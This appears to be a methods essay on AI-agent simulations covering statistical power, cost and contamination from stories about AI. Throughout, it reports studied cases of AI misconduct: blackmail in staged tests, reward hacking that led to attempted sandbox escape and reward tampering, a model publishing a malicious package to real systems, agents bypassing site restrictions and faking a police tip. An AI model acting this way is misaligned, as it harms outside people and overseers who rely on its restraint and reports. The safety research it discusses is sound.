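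In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. The games produced 329 turns and about 780,000 words of reasoning. That is a lot of text to study, but it includes only 21 observations of how a game turns out.

The broadest result, that nuclear use is common in scenarios like these, is well supported. Agents used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. If the games were a random sample, the true rate would be at least 79% with 95% confidence.

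Results for individual models rest on much less data. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline (0%) and six of its eight games with one (75%), which Payne describes as a transformation. Four losses are compatible with a true win rate of up to 53%, and an exact test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.06. GPT-5.2's median peak on the escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, also rose from 175 to 900, so a real change is plausible. But only certain scenarios had deadlines, and Payne accepts that the effects of deadline and scenario cannot be fully separated.

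Another claim, that high mutual credibility speeds up conflict, depends on the games in which models played against themselves. Two Claude agents who found each other credible used nuclear weapons on turn 4 and finished on turn 7. But two equally credible GPT-5.2 agents played for 40 turns, and two Gemini agents with low credibility crossed the nuclear threshold on turn 1. Each pairing played only one game, so a single game supports the claim and the other two are evidence against it.

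In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne calls the complete absence of concessions perhaps the most alarming result. The models made about 650 choices across 21 games. If the choices were independent, the upper bound on the rate of concessions would be about 0.5% of choices. If games are counted instead, concessions could still occur in up to 13% of them. The result is striking either way, since eight of the 30 options were concessions, but 21 games are weaker evidence than 650 independent choices would be.

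### Rule-based studies have been too small as well

Researchers may do too few runs even when each one costs little. *Controlling for false negatives in agent-based models* (Secchi and Seri, 2016) reviewed 75 rule-based models from 69 articles published between 2010 and 2013. It classified 42 as underpowered, only 4 as about right, and 10 as overpowered, meaning that even trivial differences would come out as significant. The other 19 gave too little information to calculate power. Only one article had used a power analysis to choose its number of runs.

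Whether the studies had enough power depends on the size of the effect they were looking for, which Secchi and Seri had to assume. At the usual 5% significance level, average power was 53% for small effects, below the conventional target of 80%, and 84% for medium ones. Secchi and Seri want simulations to meet a stricter standard, 95% power at the 1% level, because a modeller controls a simulation far more closely than an experimenter controls a laboratory.

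That standard is easy to meet when runs are nearly free, although Secchi and Seri note that some detailed rule-based models are slow. To detect a small difference between two conditions (0.2 standard deviations), they recommend about 875 runs of each. That would cost $115,500 with the language-model simulation above. A rule-based modeller can usually fix an underpowered study by running more simulations overnight, but a researcher using language models may need more funding.

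In *How Many Times Should One Run a Computational Simulation?*, Seri and Secchi propose power analysis as a general method for choosing the number of runs. Power analysis suits simulations that test a hypothesis about averages, but it is unnecessary for a simulation meant only to show that something can happen.

### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to save money is to use a smaller model. At Anthropic's prices, the $66 run would cost $33 with Claude Opus 5.5, $16.50 with Sonnet 5.5 and $8.25 with Haiku 4.5. Small models also made the 9,115 runs in the SILICA tests feasible. But changing the model changes the agent, so the extra runs give a more precise estimate of the smaller model's behavior, which may differ from the larger model's. Akkil and colleagues chose model variants that cost less, and warn that each company's flagship might behave differently. This matters most when the simulation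 is about frontier AI systems. One compromise is to use the small model to find interesting conditions and the expensive one to check them, but this works only if both models respond to those conditions similarly.

Waiting for prices to fall has a similar drawback. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than its predecessor, so the same budget buys 25% more runs. But those runs use a new model, so researchers can't simply pool them with the old ones.

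Caching, in which the server reuses its work on text that many prompts share, lowers the cost without changing the model. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for reading cached text with Fable 5.2, a fortieth of the normal input price. If 2,500 of the 3,000 input tokens are the same in every call, the run costs about $37, plus a small charge for storing the text. Anthropic also gives a 50% discount on requests submitted in batches that don't need an immediate response, which would lower the cost to about $18. Neither saving reduces the variety of the agents. However, caching requires the shared text to come first in the prompt, so researchers may order the instructions to save money, and this is a representation-level choice that can affect behaviour.

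Running model calls in parallel saves time. Sixty separate runs can proceed at once because they don't affect each other, and one batch can hold the same round from all sixty. Within a run, agents can act in parallel only if they don't need to see each other's latest moves. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, the regulator responds to the month's incidents and the funders act after the regulator. Having everyone act at once would be faster but would remove those reactions within the month. Emergence World keeps to New York time, so a 15-day run takes 15 days however many servers are available.

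The largest savings come from letting many similar agents share a call to the model. *Large Population Models* (2025) puts the usual limit for language-model simulations at 25 to 1,000 agents. Chopra and colleagues simulated 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic by sorting them into archetypes, groups that share characteristics such as age, sex and income. For each archetype, they asked GPT-3.5 several times whether such a person would go to work or stay at home. The share of "yes" answers became a probability, and each simulated person then made a random draw from it. One weekly decision for the whole city took about 400 calls. At 4.4 cents a call, that is less than $18, compared with about $370,000 for asking about each person separately.

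Chopra and colleagues compared this method with written rules and with individual language-model agents. They allowed 300 calls per step, so the version with individual agents could include only 300 people. They scaled the results for those people up to the city. The table shows the mean squared error of each version's forecasts.

| Agents | People simulated | Unemployment | Infections |
|---|---|---|---|
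| Archetypes | 8.4 million | 24.6 | 95 |
| Written rules | 8.4 million | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| Individual language-model agents | 300 | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The archetypes did best, and the written rules did better than the 300 individual agents. With a fixed budget, a large population of simple agents can therefore be more useful than a small population of sophisticated ones. The comparison doesn't show how 8.4 million individual agents would have performed. It also puts the rules at a slight disadvantage, because they had no term for choosing to isolate at home.

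Sharing calls makes agents somewhat less varied, as Chopra and colleagues acknowledge. Agents in the same archetype can act differently in a given week, but only by chance. An agent can't be consistently cautious or remember a relative's illness unless the modeller makes that part of the archetype, and each addition multiplies the number of calls.

Agents in the same archetype also share errors. In their validation test, Chopra and colleagues made three calls per archetype, so a group's estimated probability could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the model is split evenly, all three answers will agree a quarter of the time, and everyone in the group will then do the same thing. Simulating millions of people doesn't average this out, because the whole group uses the same three answers. In a test with one, three and six calls per archetype, GPT-3.5's results improved considerably at the higher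 numbers.

Archetypes suit large populations in which many people face nearly the same decision. They could represent the consumers in a simulated AI market, but they would save almost nothing on its six companies, because each company has its own strategy and history and would need its own archetype.

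## Behaviour borrowed from stories about AI

Running a simulation more times averages out chance, but it can't remove an influence that every run shares, such as the writing about AI in a language model's training data. Before a model learns to chat, it learns to continue text, and plenty of text about powerful AI systems describes them deceiving their makers or refusing to be switched off. If a simulation's prompt resembles the opening of such a story, the model may continue it the way those stories usually go.

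The best-known case is a staged test that Anthropic published in 2025. In one version, an AI agent with the goal of serving American interests reads a company's email and learns that somebody called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes resorted to blackmail in scenarios like this. The affair resembles a detail planted early in a thriller for a character to use later, whereas a real inbox is full of details that never become relevant.

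Suppose an AI agent controls the lagging lab's budget in the two-lab model, and the modeller wants to know whether falling behind makes the agent hide failed safety tests. The prompt mentions a race, a secret and a planned shutdown, and in most runs the agent hides the failures. It might have done so even without a rival, because that is how AI characters behave in stories with these elements, so these runs alone do not show that competition caused the deception.

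### Changing what a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation in the most direct way, by changing the training text. The researchers trained four models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. Each model has 6.9 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

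Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one aligned with the developers' wishes and one misaligned. In one question, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The invented documents covered the situations in the 2,671 main questions but not those in the 1,503 held-out questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when told that it was an AI assistant.

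| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Natural | 45% | 40% |
| Natural plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Natural plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about AI affected the model's behaviour. The good examples helped almost as much on the held-out questions as on the others, so the model had not simply memorised the answers.

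The bad examples had a much smaller effect. Each main question had, on average, nearly 2,800 documents in which an AI chose the misaligned action, but they raised the misalignment rate by only six points, from 45% to 51%, and had no effect on the held-out questions. Choosing at random would give 50%, so neither rate shows a strong preference for the misaligned action. The 14-point gap between the filtered and natural models is stronger evidence that ordinary writing about AI does harm.

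All four models went through the same post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Afterwards, the model that had read extra documents about badly behaved AI chose fewer misaligned actions than the one that had read only natural text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. The harm did last when they added the bad examples only near the end of the initial training. The benefit of the good examples also lasted, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on them chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained only on natural text. Simulations nearly always use post-trained models, so the amount of text about badly behaved AI in the training data is a poor guide to how the agents will behave.

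The experiment also varied more than stories. The filter removed news and AI safety research along with fiction, and the invented documents included research papers and lecture transcripts as well as science fiction and film plots. The results therefore don't show whether novels or safety papers have more influence. Published accounts of simulated takeovers are also text about AI, so such research may help shape the models that later researchers use.

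Like many simulations, the experiment has too few runs. Training one model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so there is only one model per condition. The error bars in the paper show variation across eight ways of formatting the questions, not variation between training runs.

### Names, good examples and the missing cause

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines the staged tests, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail test, so neither can have been recalling the published experiment. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, think that the model treats the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and falls back on expectations from its initial training about how an AI assistant behaves.

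One piece of evidence is that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI character had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate was high in both cases. Safety training teaches the model how a character called Claude behaves, and a different name may weaken the connection to that character.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained an early version of a model on 14 million tokens of openly fictional stories in which an AI behaves well. Misconduct in the staged tests fell significantly, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail. Training an experimental model on a larger collection reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That collection also included documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, so the whole drop can't be attributed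 to the stories.

These experiments measured the effects of a name and of extra training, but not where the misconduct came from. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction, but they never trained a model without science fiction to test this. Anthropic's public statement was firmer. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports the company's belief that the "original source" was internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

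A remedy's success doesn't show what caused the problem, and here another remedy worked at least as well without any stories. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Average misconduct across three staged tests fell from 22% to about 1%. If a remedy's success were enough to blame science fiction for the blackmail, this result would be equally good grounds for blaming a shortage of good advice.

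The evidence for a gap in safety training is better. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' safety training consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the staged tests gave the model control of tools such as email. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations made misconduct fall faster, even though the tools were no use for the task. So the model probably did revert to behaviour it had learned earlier in situations that safety training had not covered. That behaviour could come from science fiction, safety papers, or the many stories in which people blackmail each other.

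Some behaviour that looks like science fiction comes from training that rewards cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks in which the model could earn its reward by cheating. In simulations, the model then tried to escape from its sandbox, attack internal systems and alter its own reward function, according to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026). It had shown no comparable behaviour before this training. A reader who saw only the transcripts could easily think the model was imitating a film.

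### How long a result lasts

After the blackmail test, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 partly on scenarios that closely resembled the staged tests. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those scenarios. From Opus 4.5 onwards, Anthropic dropped the lookalike scenarios and used the broader methods, including the constitution documents. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same family of tests.

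A takeover simulated with a 2025 model may therefore depend on a gap in training that its developer has since tried to close. Payne's nuclear games, for example, used Claude Sonnet 4. If somebody reran them with a current Claude model and got calmer leaders, the difference would be evidence about Anthropic's training and not about nuclear crises. Good behaviour may also reflect training. The Claude agents that committed no crimes in Emergence World were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which came after the change in training. Good behaviour from Sonnet 4.5 would be the hardest to interpret, because that model had been trained on similar scenes.

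Old results aren't necessarily wrong, though. In July 2026, a follow-up to the well-known blackmail test, published on Anthropic's alignment blog, described four further kinds of failure in staged scenarios: agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human to act on their behalf. Agents that no longer resort to blackmail in a simulation may still fail in other ways, so the modeller has to check for those too.

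### Models that play villains badly

Safety training can also distort a simulation in the opposite direction, by making bad characters too good. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Another language model scored the performances, deducting points for anything out of character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

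The drop is by far the largest for egoists. This is a problem for simulations of an AI race, most of which need agents that put their own interests first, though few need a sadist. A company that cuts its safety budget to protect its market share, and then plays down the cut to the regulator, counts as an egoist on this scale.

When models did play villains, they often replaced scheming with open hostility. In one scene from a fantasy novel, a manipulative queen tries to talk her way into a suspicious king's tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned the scene into a shouting match with insults and physical threats. If an AI system in a takeover simulation behaved like that, its overseers would notice at once, and the simulation would make oversight look more effective than it would be against a quiet deceiver.

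Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, but their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the decline itself. They single out the Claude models as strongly safety-trained and poor at playing villains, yet Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 scored lower than any Claude model. They also report that models have particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, but in their own figures loyal characters lost more points than manipulative ones at every moral level that included both. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would be a better test of their explanation.

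Stories about AI may lead a model to add a dramatic betrayal that the situation gave no reason for, while safety training may remove the ordinary self-interest that the modeller wanted to study. These effects don't cancel out. If every lab in a simulation keeps its promises, the agreement between them may work, or the model may only be bad at playing a cheat.

### Recognising a staged test

A model may also treat a scenario as a test. It might then behave better than it otherwise would because it is being evaluated, or worse because nothing real is at stake. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from an accident in which models treated the real world as a simulation.

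In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents from hacking exercises. The prompts gave Claude a fictional target and said that Claude had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model wrote repeatedly in its reasoning that the environment was simulated.

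Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions. The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model did not address whether the system was real in 27% of cases. But in the other 72%, it attributed the evidence to the simulation.

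In the next experiment, Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload and planted signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went beyond the exercise stayed at about 45%. This experiment matters more than the previous one for anyone who reads simulation transcripts, because the signs changed what the model wrote far more than what it did. An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the original upload in every replay, but in 22% of them the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

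The Mythos 5 experiment is a reason not to rely on remarks like "this is probably a test" in a transcript when deciding whether to discard a run or excuse what the agent did in it. Anthropic relied on such remarks in July, when it attributed the attacks to the models' apparent belief that the targets were part of the exercise. In September it said it should have avoided such strong claims.

Rebuilding the incident as a simulation didn't establish how newer models would act outside one. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. A model that attacks only fake targets is much less dangerous than one that also attacks real ones, but the two can behave the same way in a simulation. Anthropic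 is therefore cautious about generalising from these rates.

### When role-play is a real risk

People who run takeover simulations can reasonably argue that their results matter even if the agents are acting out stories, because the same model, trained on the same text, also works for real customers. A real crisis with the same features as a staged one might bring out the same behaviour, and blackmail would harm its victim even if the model was playing a part. The Mythos 5 incident supports this argument, since the fiction was in the prompt but the 15 systems were real. The effect of the name also supports it, because companies often deploy a model under a name of their own.

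The strength of this reply depends on how closely the staged scenario resembles real use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes what Claude did wrong on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a limit in one of its tools. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the hacking incidents and says they had minimal impact.

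Most of this misconduct looks like stubbornness about finishing a task. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online analysis tool, found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to complete its calculations. An unreleased model submitted a real government form because the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. Such behaviour can be explained without science fiction, since training may have rewarded it. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, Anthropic is removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around restrictions.

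In the case closest to storytelling, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip to a real police department. It was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. It filled in the tip form as a witness who remembered seeing someone matching the description, although the page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic interprets the transcript as the model producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. The tip was an ordinary witness statement with no rebellious AI in it.

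The October cases are evidence that a simulation built around a takeover plot can miss the more common ways models go wrong. They do not show that the dramatic failures never happen outside simulations. Anthropic reports only the cases it has found so far in its own evaluations and internal use, without a rate, and very few of those situations can have involved both a threat to delete the model and a secret it could exploit.

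How far the reply succeeds depends on what the agent represents. It fails if the agent represents a lab's strategy team or a regulator, because people make those decisions in the real world. Those people may have read the same novels, but there is no reason to expect the novels to affect a budget meeting as they affect a model's output, so behaviour that comes from stories about AI contaminates the simulation.

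If the agent represents the same model in real use, its behaviour is relevant, but the risk also depends on how often such situations arise, which only data from real use can show. Suppose a model commits blackmail in 65% of staged crises, and one real conversation in a million contains such a crisis. With 100 million conversations a day, there would be 65 cases of blackmail a day. If crises were a thousand times rarer, there would be about one case every two weeks. Both estimates assume that the model reacts to a real crisis as it does to a staged one.

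An agent that stands for a future AI system is the hardest case, because the real system will have been trained on different text, including reports of these tests, and will have gone through different safety training. The change from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 shows how much a company can alter the relevant behaviour between versions.

### Separating the story from the mechanism

A modeller can test for borrowed behaviour by telling the same situation without AI. In the example of the agent that hides failed safety tests, the retold version could feature a ferry company's manager who hides failed hull inspections. The choices, the payoffs and the chance of discovery stay the same. The modeller then runs both versions with and without a lead for the competitor. Suppose the agent hides the failures in these shares of runs:

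| Version | Behind the competitor | Level with the competitor |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent at a lab | 60% | 55% |
| Manager at a ferry company | 15% | 10% |

These figures are invented. A study that ran only the first cell would report that an AI agent under competitive pressure hides failures 60% of the time, and many readers would blame the competition. In the full table, falling behind adds five percentage points in either version, while the AI setting adds 45. Detecting the 45-point difference with 80% power takes about 17 runs per cell, but detecting the five-point effect of competition in the AI version takes about 1,500.

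The retelling works best when the agents stand for companies or regulators, because a ferry company can face nearly the same incentives as a lab. It is less exact when the agent stands for an AI system, because deletion differs from dismissal and a human manager can't copy himself to another server. Part of the 45-point difference could be a sensible response to these different circumstances, and the modeller would have to change them one at a time to check this.

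Agents' names need testing too, and a neutral name is harder to choose than it seems. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant on a fictional Anthropic safety team. Its instructions included "do the right thing, even when it's hard". After finding conflicting results in a safety evaluation and raising them with colleagues, Atlas decided to email Anthropic's chief executive. The name removed the link to Claude, and the instruction would suit the hero of a film about a whistleblower. To find out how much either mattered, a researcher could rerun the scene with the name Claude, several ordinary human names and a plain label such as "Agent 2", then repeat it without the instruction. As with wording in general, the spread of results across versions is more informative than the result of any one version.

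Using several models is only a limited help. If Claude, GPT and Gemini agents all stage a takeover, the result doesn't depend on one company's post-training, but all three models were trained on much of the same internet text. The models from Tice and colleagues' experiment would make a better comparison because they differ only in their training text about AI. They are publicly available but too weak for long scenarios with tools.

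An easier check is to show the opening prompt to a fresh copy of the model and ask how a story that began this way would continue. If the answer matches what happened in the simulation, the modeller should suspect that the agents were following a plot. The match wouldn't prove it, because a sensible forecast of the situation might be the same.

Using different models can also make it impossible to separate the effects of the role from those of the model if each model plays only one role. One 2026 simulation of the race to build artificial general intelligence had Claude play Anthropic, GPT play OpenAI, Gemini play Google DeepMind and a DeepSeek model play DeepSeek. The Claude agent consistently improved most on its starting position. The cause could be how Claude plays, the resources and values that the simulation assigned to Anthropic, or text about Anthropic in Claude's training data. The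 DeepSeek agent kept becoming more transparent and democratic, contrary to its assigned values, and the simulation's builders could not explain why.

Four models and four labs make 16 possible pairings, of which this design uses only four. Rotating the models through the roles would cover all 16 in four sets of runs. The role would explain the result if the agent playing Anthropic did best whichever model played it, and the model would explain it if Claude did best at every lab. The scoring could also favour some models. Claude, GPT and Gemini models graded the agents' behaviour, so every player except DeepSeek had a model from its own family on the panel.

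## Tracing the cause of an outcome

Retelling a scenario without AI tests one suspected cause, but a modeller using language-model agents can rarely be sure of having thought of them all. With rule-based agents, the modeller can list every possible cause, because everything that affects a decision is in the code, the starting values or the random draws.

The Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969, describes how a new product spreads and has only two causes. People adopt the product because of advertising, which has strength *p*, or because other people already have it, which has strength *q*. If *F* is the share of people who have adopted so far, the share who adopt in the next year is

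(*p* + *qF*)(1 − *F*).

With *p* = 0.01 and *q* = 0.15, 1% of people adopt in the first year. Adoption speeds up until a share of (*q* − *p*)/(2*q*), or about 47%, have the product, and then slows down, producing an S-shaped curve. If the modeller removes imitation by setting *q* to zero, adoption is fastest at the start and the S disappears. The formula also shows that an S-curve appears only if *q* is larger than *p*. The algebra establishes this for all values of *p* and *q*, whereas running the model could show it only for the values tried.

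### Rebuilding a simple model with language-model agents

*Too human to model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2026) describes a thought experiment in which language models replace the rule in the Bass model. In it, 100 consumers talk to each other and then decide whether to buy. One consumer, Novy, loves new technology, and another, Stony, distrusts it.

The first difficulty is that a step in the Bass model usually represents a year, but a conversation takes minutes. The modeller must either let one chat between Novy and Stony represent a year of changing opinions, which nobody knows how to validate, or pay for a huge number of chats, most of them trivial.

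The modeller also faces a dilemma over whether to give the agents decision rules. Without rules, the agents may talk about unrelated things and never decide whether to buy. If the modeller tells them to buy once enough of their friends have bought, the conversations serve no purpose and the simulation is again a rule-based model, but slower and more expensive to run.

The last dilemma comes after the run, when the modeller has a curve and a mass of text. If the curve rises too fast, the modeller has no parameter like *q* to lower and must instead rewrite a persona or change the memory system and try again, without knowing which change should help. Zeng and colleagues therefore rate language-model agents as a weak fit for explanation but a moderate one for description.

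A modeller can still run systematic experiments, such as comparing runs with and without advertisements or hiding the neighbours' purchases, so calling them almost impossible goes too far. The time problem is also milder for a simulated AI lab, since real strategy teams meet to set budgets. However, the modeller no longer has a complete list of causes. The language model was probably trained on text about S-curves, and no setting removes that knowledge.

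The same problem affects the two-lab simulation. In the rule-based version, once the lagging lab's reaction is set to zero, nothing else can make it cut safety. In the language-model version, deleting "you trail the leader by one point" from the prompt removes the information about the gap, but not what the model has learned about competition, start-ups and safety budgets. If the lab still cuts safety, the modeller knows that the sentence was unnecessary but not what caused the cut. If the lab stops cutting, the sentence mattered, but perhaps only in combination with that background knowledge, which was present in both sets of runs.

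### The right result from the wrong mechanism

Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers. Sliding one along the other adds two lengths, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying. Like the procedure that draws Epstein's fern, the sticks get the right result in the wrong way, since hardly anyone multiplies like this in their head. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, borrow this example from the philosopher Carl Craver to separate producing a phenomenon from producing it by a plausible mechanism. They propose a scale with four levels, which they illustrate with a simulated social network:

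- At level 0, the simulation runs but has no defined outcome to explain. Agents post and reply while the researcher watches.
- At level 1, it produces a defined outcome, such as posts splitting into two clusters of opinion. The cause could be the prompts, the network, the feed or some mixture of these.
- At level 2, the researcher proposes a mechanism and states which parts of the simulation represent which parts of the world. For example, users engage with posts they agree with, and the feed promotes whatever gets engagement.
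- At level 3, there is evidence that bears on the proposal. The starting opinions might come from a survey, and weakening the feed's amplification might reduce the split.

Schelling's model is at level 2 because its thresholds did not come from data. The two-lab rule is also at level 2, because its value of 0.1 was invented. The Anasazi model reaches level 3 because its harvest figures come from tree rings and soil analysis.

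To reach level 2, a language-model simulation needs the extra assumption that the training text contains the relevant patterns of human behaviour and that these patterns drive the agents' answers. Zhao and colleagues think researchers have to test this assumption empirically for each subject. The assumption is harder to defend for AI labs than for social media users, because budget meetings produce far less public text than online arguments.

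They also found that many papers treat evidence about a single agent as evidence about the whole simulation. For instance, one paper supported its account of how fake news spreads through a population by showing that its agents could share news in keeping with their personalities and friendships. But agents can do this even in a simulation that gets the spread across the population wrong.

The scale is more useful as a set of questions than as a grade. When two reviewers rated the same 15 papers, their agreement was only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In two cases, one reviewer gave a 3 and the other a 0. With clearer instructions, agreement reached 0.50 for claims about agents but only 0.26 for claims about whole simulations. Level 3 is also easy to reach, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires relevant evidence but not a correct hypothesis.

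### Agents that recognise the experiment

Agents trained on the research literature may recognise a well-known experiment and act out its published result, so the outcome comes from a wrong mechanism that is unique to such agents. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) lists this among six common flaws in simulations of human groups and proposes six principles to prevent them, whose initials spell PIMMUR. Its September 2026 version audits 576 studies from 350 papers.

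| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or personality | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
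| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the outcome with human data, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. The figures for minimal control are the least certain, because the six language models that judged the studies often disagreed. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%.

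*The PIMMUR Principles* tested unawareness by giving each study's instructions to the same six models and asking what the simulation was for. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases overall, and in about 84% of cases for games and social dilemmas. In an earlier pilot, older models answered correctly in 50.8% of cases. The paper attributes the rise to more capable models, but the pilot also covered a different set of only 39 papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability.

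An agent may be able to name an experiment when asked without being influenced by it. The best evidence of influence comes from a simulation of social balance, Fritz Heider's 1946 theory that people prefer consistent relationships and so side with their friends against their friends' enemies. In the original simulation, agents were told which of them were friends and which were enemies, then asked to update their own relationships. The groups ended up balanced 60.7% of the time, and agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In a redesigned version, agents had to work out the relationships from a group discussion. Groups then ended up balanced 34.4% of the time, and an agent with two friends who were enemies typically noticed the conflict but stayed friends with both.

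This result suggests that the agents had been repeating a textbook pattern, but the redesign also removed information they needed to tell friends from enemies. Personas mattered too, since a version with more varied agents was 14 points less balanced than the original. A cleaner test would keep the relationships visible and change only how recognisable they are, for example by describing them as trade agreements between invented towns.

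The reported effects weakened in three of four other reproductions. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. Without that instruction, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. Effects also weakened in a rumour chain and a test of herd behaviour. But in a simulation of growing friendship networks, the original pattern remained after the redesign.

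Agents may recognise a study without reproducing its known result. The six models identified the purpose of public goods and shared-resource studies about 91% of the time, yet in the SILICA tests, ten of eleven models failed to show the well-known decline in contributions. The SILICA models were much smaller and may not have recognised the game, but the result is still a reason not to assume that recall always pushes agents towards the textbook answer, and modellers can't correct for an error without knowing its direction.

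*The PIMMUR Principles* offers no way to suppress what a model knows. It suggests trying models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B, which shouldn't know about experiments devised after about 1950. That might work for a study of conformity, but a model with no knowledge of the past 75 years couldn't play an AI lab. The principles also don't apply when a group of AI systems is itself the subject of the study.

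### Are real decision-makers any less opaque?

Defenders of language-model agents can reply that researchers can't observe a chief executive's reasoning either. Executives give reasons that may not be their real ones, and they have also read books about strategy. Human participants also guess what experiments are about. In 1959 Martin Orne reported an effect that appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Psychology and economics have made progress despite these problems, and causes are hard to identify in conventional simulations too, as Zeng and colleagues concede.

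The reply works for claims about the effect of a change. A drug trial can show that a drug helps before anyone knows how, and a simulation can show that a rule about incident reports changes what the agents do. The reply also works if the agents represent themselves, because the opaque language model is then the system under study.

Experiments on a language model are not enough to explain an outcome when the model represents a person or an institution, such as a board. Although experiments on a real board provide evidence about it even if its reasoning is opaque, researchers who experiment on a model playing the board must show separately that the two work alike. Replacing one opaque decision-maker with another also defeats much of the purpose of a simulation, which is to be easier to understand than the world.

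A language model is easier to study than a board in some ways. Researchers can prompt it for reasons in every round, put it in the same situation hundreds of times with one thing changed, and, if its weights are public, examine its internal computations.

### Asking the agent for its reasons

The agents' own explanations are the easiest evidence to collect, but also the easiest to over-interpret, because a language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, the agents give their explanations after making their choices. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' explanations in general as justifications after the fact, but does not test this claim.

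Direct tests of whether an agent's written reasoning reveals the cause of its actions have given mixed results. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, the planted signs changed what the model wrote far more than what it did, so its reasoning was a poor guide to its actions. In the fake news simulation, agents copied the instruction about confirmation bias into their reasoning, and removing the instruction reduced their belief in the news, so their reasoning reflected a real cause.

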